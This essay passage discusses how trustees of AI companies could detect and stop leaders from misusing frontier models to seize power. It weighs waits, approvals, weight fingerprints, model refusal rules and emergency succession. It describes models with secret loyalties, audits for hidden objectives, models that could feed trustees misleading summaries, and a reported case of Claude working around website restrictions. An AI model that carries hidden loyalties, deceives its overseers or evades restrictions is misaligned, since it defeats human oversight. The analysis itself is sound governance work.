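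Even a 14-day wait could matter a good deal. In the invented example with a 30-day window, two of the three boards acted too late, at 33 and 39 days. If the leaders had needed one new model to get beyond the boards' reach, the wait would have extended the window to 44 days, and both boards would have acted in time.

The effect grows if leaders need several models in a row. Suppose they need three, and have to wait after training each one before they can use it:

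| Wait after each model | Total if each model takes 40 days | Total if each model takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 162 days | 72 days |
| 60 days | 300 days | 210 days |
| 90 days | 390 days | 300 days |

A fixed wait therefore helps most when progress is fastest, which is when trustees need it. But the table overstates the benefit, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

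Leaders planning to misuse AI would also be the least likely to observe a voluntary wait. They could ignore it, or call their project safety research, which Anthropic exempts if it considers the model safe for internal use. The wait would bind them only if somebody else, such as an evaluator, could see what the new model was doing, or somebody such as a regulator could stop it. Congress may not create such a regulator soon. Radar Digital reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has criticised the computing threshold in Anthropic's proposals because it could catch smaller developers.

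### Approval by more than one person

Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to use a model without guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) unless several people approve. It also proposes that different teams control different stages of development, and that security measures work even against the most senior executives. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, which covers part of what Forethought proposes.

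A rule requiring a second signature could also cover the company's largest internal uses of AI. If it applied to every job that takes at least 5% of the company's computers, it would cover at most 20 jobs at once, few enough for one person to understand. Each request would leave a record, so the rule would speed up detection as well as slow the leaders down.

The weakness is that both signatories usually work for the same chief executive. A second signature from a loyal deputy adds nothing, so the trustees would have to choose one of them. Leaders might respond by splitting a project into smaller jobs or by claiming an emergency exemption. They might also complain, perhaps truthfully, that the approvals were making them lose the race. Forethought accepts that clumsy safeguards are easier to get rid of. A rule that delays one job in a thousand by an hour would probably last longer than one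 that annoys every engineer.

### Outside access to the strongest models

Forethought also proposes giving people outside the leadership access to the company's best AI. The company would share systems that are good at strategy with the public where possible, and otherwise with a group that includes employees, board members, auditors and all political parties. Employees and auditors would get the systems that are good at AI research, which they could use to look for secret loyalties. This would help trustees detect problems sooner and reduce the leaders' advantage.

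METR's staff can use some of Anthropic's internal tools, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether its trustees can use unreleased models. Trustees would need more than the ability to chat with those models. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not.

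Leaders could give trustees a weaker or altered model and keep the real one. To detect this, Forethought proposes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. Trustees could compare fingerprints to check that they had the model the company was running. This would not reveal a secret loyalty built into the model before the first fingerprint, or a second model that the company had not disclosed.

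### Rules for the models themselves

A company can train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Forethought recommends that models follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI. Anthropic adopted a version of this in January 2026 in its new constitution, a document used to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution tells Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, gain extreme power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The reasoning is close to Forethought's, in that Claude should refuse as a soldier or civil servant might have done in a past power grab.

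If models reliably obeyed such a rule, leaders would need human accomplices again, and boards would have more time to respond. The rule would do less to help outsiders detect a coup attempt. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup, but Claude's constitution largely rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Under the constitution, if Claude has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic, it should stop helping and become passive, without resorting to deception or sabotage.

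A disputed dismissal would be harder for trustees to handle. Claude's constitution gives the final say on safety to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, which ought to favour a chief executive whom the board has lawfully appointed. But two people might each tell Claude that they hold the job, and Claude would be more likely to believe the one who controls its instructions. Trustees could ask for a way to prove to the company's AI systems whom they have appointed, such as a digital signature that management can't issue.

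Models also break rules, as Claude did when it worked around restrictions on real websites. Many of a power-seeking leader's requests would look like ordinary lobbying or security work, especially when split into small pieces. And the constitution doesn't cover every specialised model that Anthropic trains. Leaders could train one with no such rules, so Forethought suggests that companies avoid making models without guardrails, or at least control them closely.

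### A successor who has already agreed

Trustees could choose an emergency successor in advance and keep the choice up to date. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had no replacement whom the staff would accept, while Tata Sons had one the day it dismissed its leader. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have emergency succession guidelines, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has no equivalent rule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a plan under which trustees choose the successor without management.

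The successor should have agreed in advance to take the job, and the trustees' lawyers could have letters ready for the banks and cloud providers. That would shorten the time needed to make the decision and enforce it. Leaders who learned the successor's name could sideline that person or win them over, so trustees would be wise to have a second choice from outside the company. An internal candidate would also have an incentive to see the chief executive dismissed.

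### What determined leaders could undo

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives two reasons for having them anyway. Some are hard for a leader to remove alone, because people who would lose information or influence would object. And many leaders would be opportunists, who might never consider seizing power unless they found they could do it easily.

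The second reason is more convincing for AI companies than it may sound, because a chief executive may gradually acquire sole use of an extraordinary system without having planned to. Small obstacles could be enough to stop that. They would be much less effective against someone who had been planning for a year, but even that person would have to remove them one by one, and trustees could treat each removal as a warning.

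### False alarms, leaks and trustees who misbehave

Faster trustees would make more mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance in any quarter that a company's leaders are seriously misusing its AI. The trustees' investigators would notice 90% of real cases, but they would also raise a false alarm in 2% of innocent quarters. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

*(0.005 × 0.9) ÷ (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 18%.*

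More than four alarms in five would be false, even with investigators this good. Dismissing the chief executive after every alarm would be absurd, and the staff would probably side with management for years after the first mistaken dismissal. Freezing one project for three days while someone investigates would be much easier to justify. So trustees who want to act early need the power to take small, reversible steps as well as the power to dismiss the chief executive.

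A second drawback is the risk of leaks. Trustees who can read a lab's records are targets for spies and competitors, and most trustees have other jobs and use ordinary computers. One missing laptop could give competitors the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The investigators could reduce this risk by working only on the company's premises and taking away conclusions instead of data.

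A trustee could also misuse the new powers, for example by freezing the data centres and demanding something in return for unfreezing them. Outsiders or insiders would have a strong reason to bribe an investigator with full administrative access. Trustees should therefore have read-only access to records, and the power to stop work but not direct it. A freeze could lapse after a few days unless a court or the whole board renewed it.

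Finally, trustees will need AI to read millions of log entries, and the obvious supplier is the company they oversee. If the company's model had a secret loyalty, or management had merely told it to treat some project as routine, the trustees might get a reassuring summary that left out the important part. An openly available model running on the trustees' own computers would be less capable, but management couldn't tamper with it. The trustees could use both models and investigate any differences between their summaries.

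### The argument from Ben & Jerry's

A more basic objection is that trustees like these are dangerous however well they are equipped. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that "self-appointed mission guardians", who can overrule a company's investors for the sake of a mission and answer to nobody, may do too much. Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, suggests that Altman's return in 2023 showed how far OpenAI might already have drifted from its original commitments.

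Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled their differences in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

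The directors had therefore hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and they see it again at OpenAI in 2023. The directors there nearly destroyed the company and lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' failsafe may have spared Anthropic a similar crisis, although they accept that it also weakens the guardians.

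The paper's claims are more modest than its title might suggest. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because those companies' trustees want much the same thing as investors. They acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

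Another explanation for both failures is that the guardians started something they could not finish. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a policy, but Unilever ran the business. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but the staff would not work for anyone else. In each case the mission suffered because the intervention failed, so the cases support preparing guardians better at least as much as weakening them.

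The conflict that worries Fried and Reiter is sharpest when trustees give up profits for a contested idea of the public good, as in a disputed boycott. A secret bid for power is less likely to cause that conflict, because most investors would want the trustees to stop a chief executive who was diverting the company's computers to a private project. Fried and Reiter are right that the same people would hold both powers. Trustees who used an emergency freeze to win an ordinary argument would deserve to lose the power to impose one.

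### Trustees who call for help

Perhaps trustees should leave final enforcement to people with more power. Their job would be to notice that something is wrong and stop what they can for a few days. On the first day, they would send their evidence to a court and the attorney general, and ask for an order addressed to the owner of the data centres. A judge would look at the evidence before anything permanent happened, which would limit the damage from false alarms. Trustees would also find it harder to seize power themselves, and would not need to be more popular than the chief executive.

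Outside enforcement should appeal to people who distrust self-regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

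There may be nobody ready to respond. No American agency has powers over AI companies like the FDIC's over banks, or a team that could run a data centre at short notice. Lawsuits for damages usually come after the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own. Amodei also doubts that governments can act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

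Courts can be quicker than that, as the Hershey case showed. Trustees could save them time by preparing the papers beforehand, and could also agree with the data centres' owners on what proof the owners would accept.

Governments can also abuse an emergency. Forethought lists heads of state alongside AI company leaders among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and a president who took over a lab at the trustees' invitation might not give it back. To counter concentrated power in general, Forethought proposes informing several bodies, including legislators from every major party. Trustees could do the same, and ask for a court order that limits what both the government and the company's leaders may do with the company.
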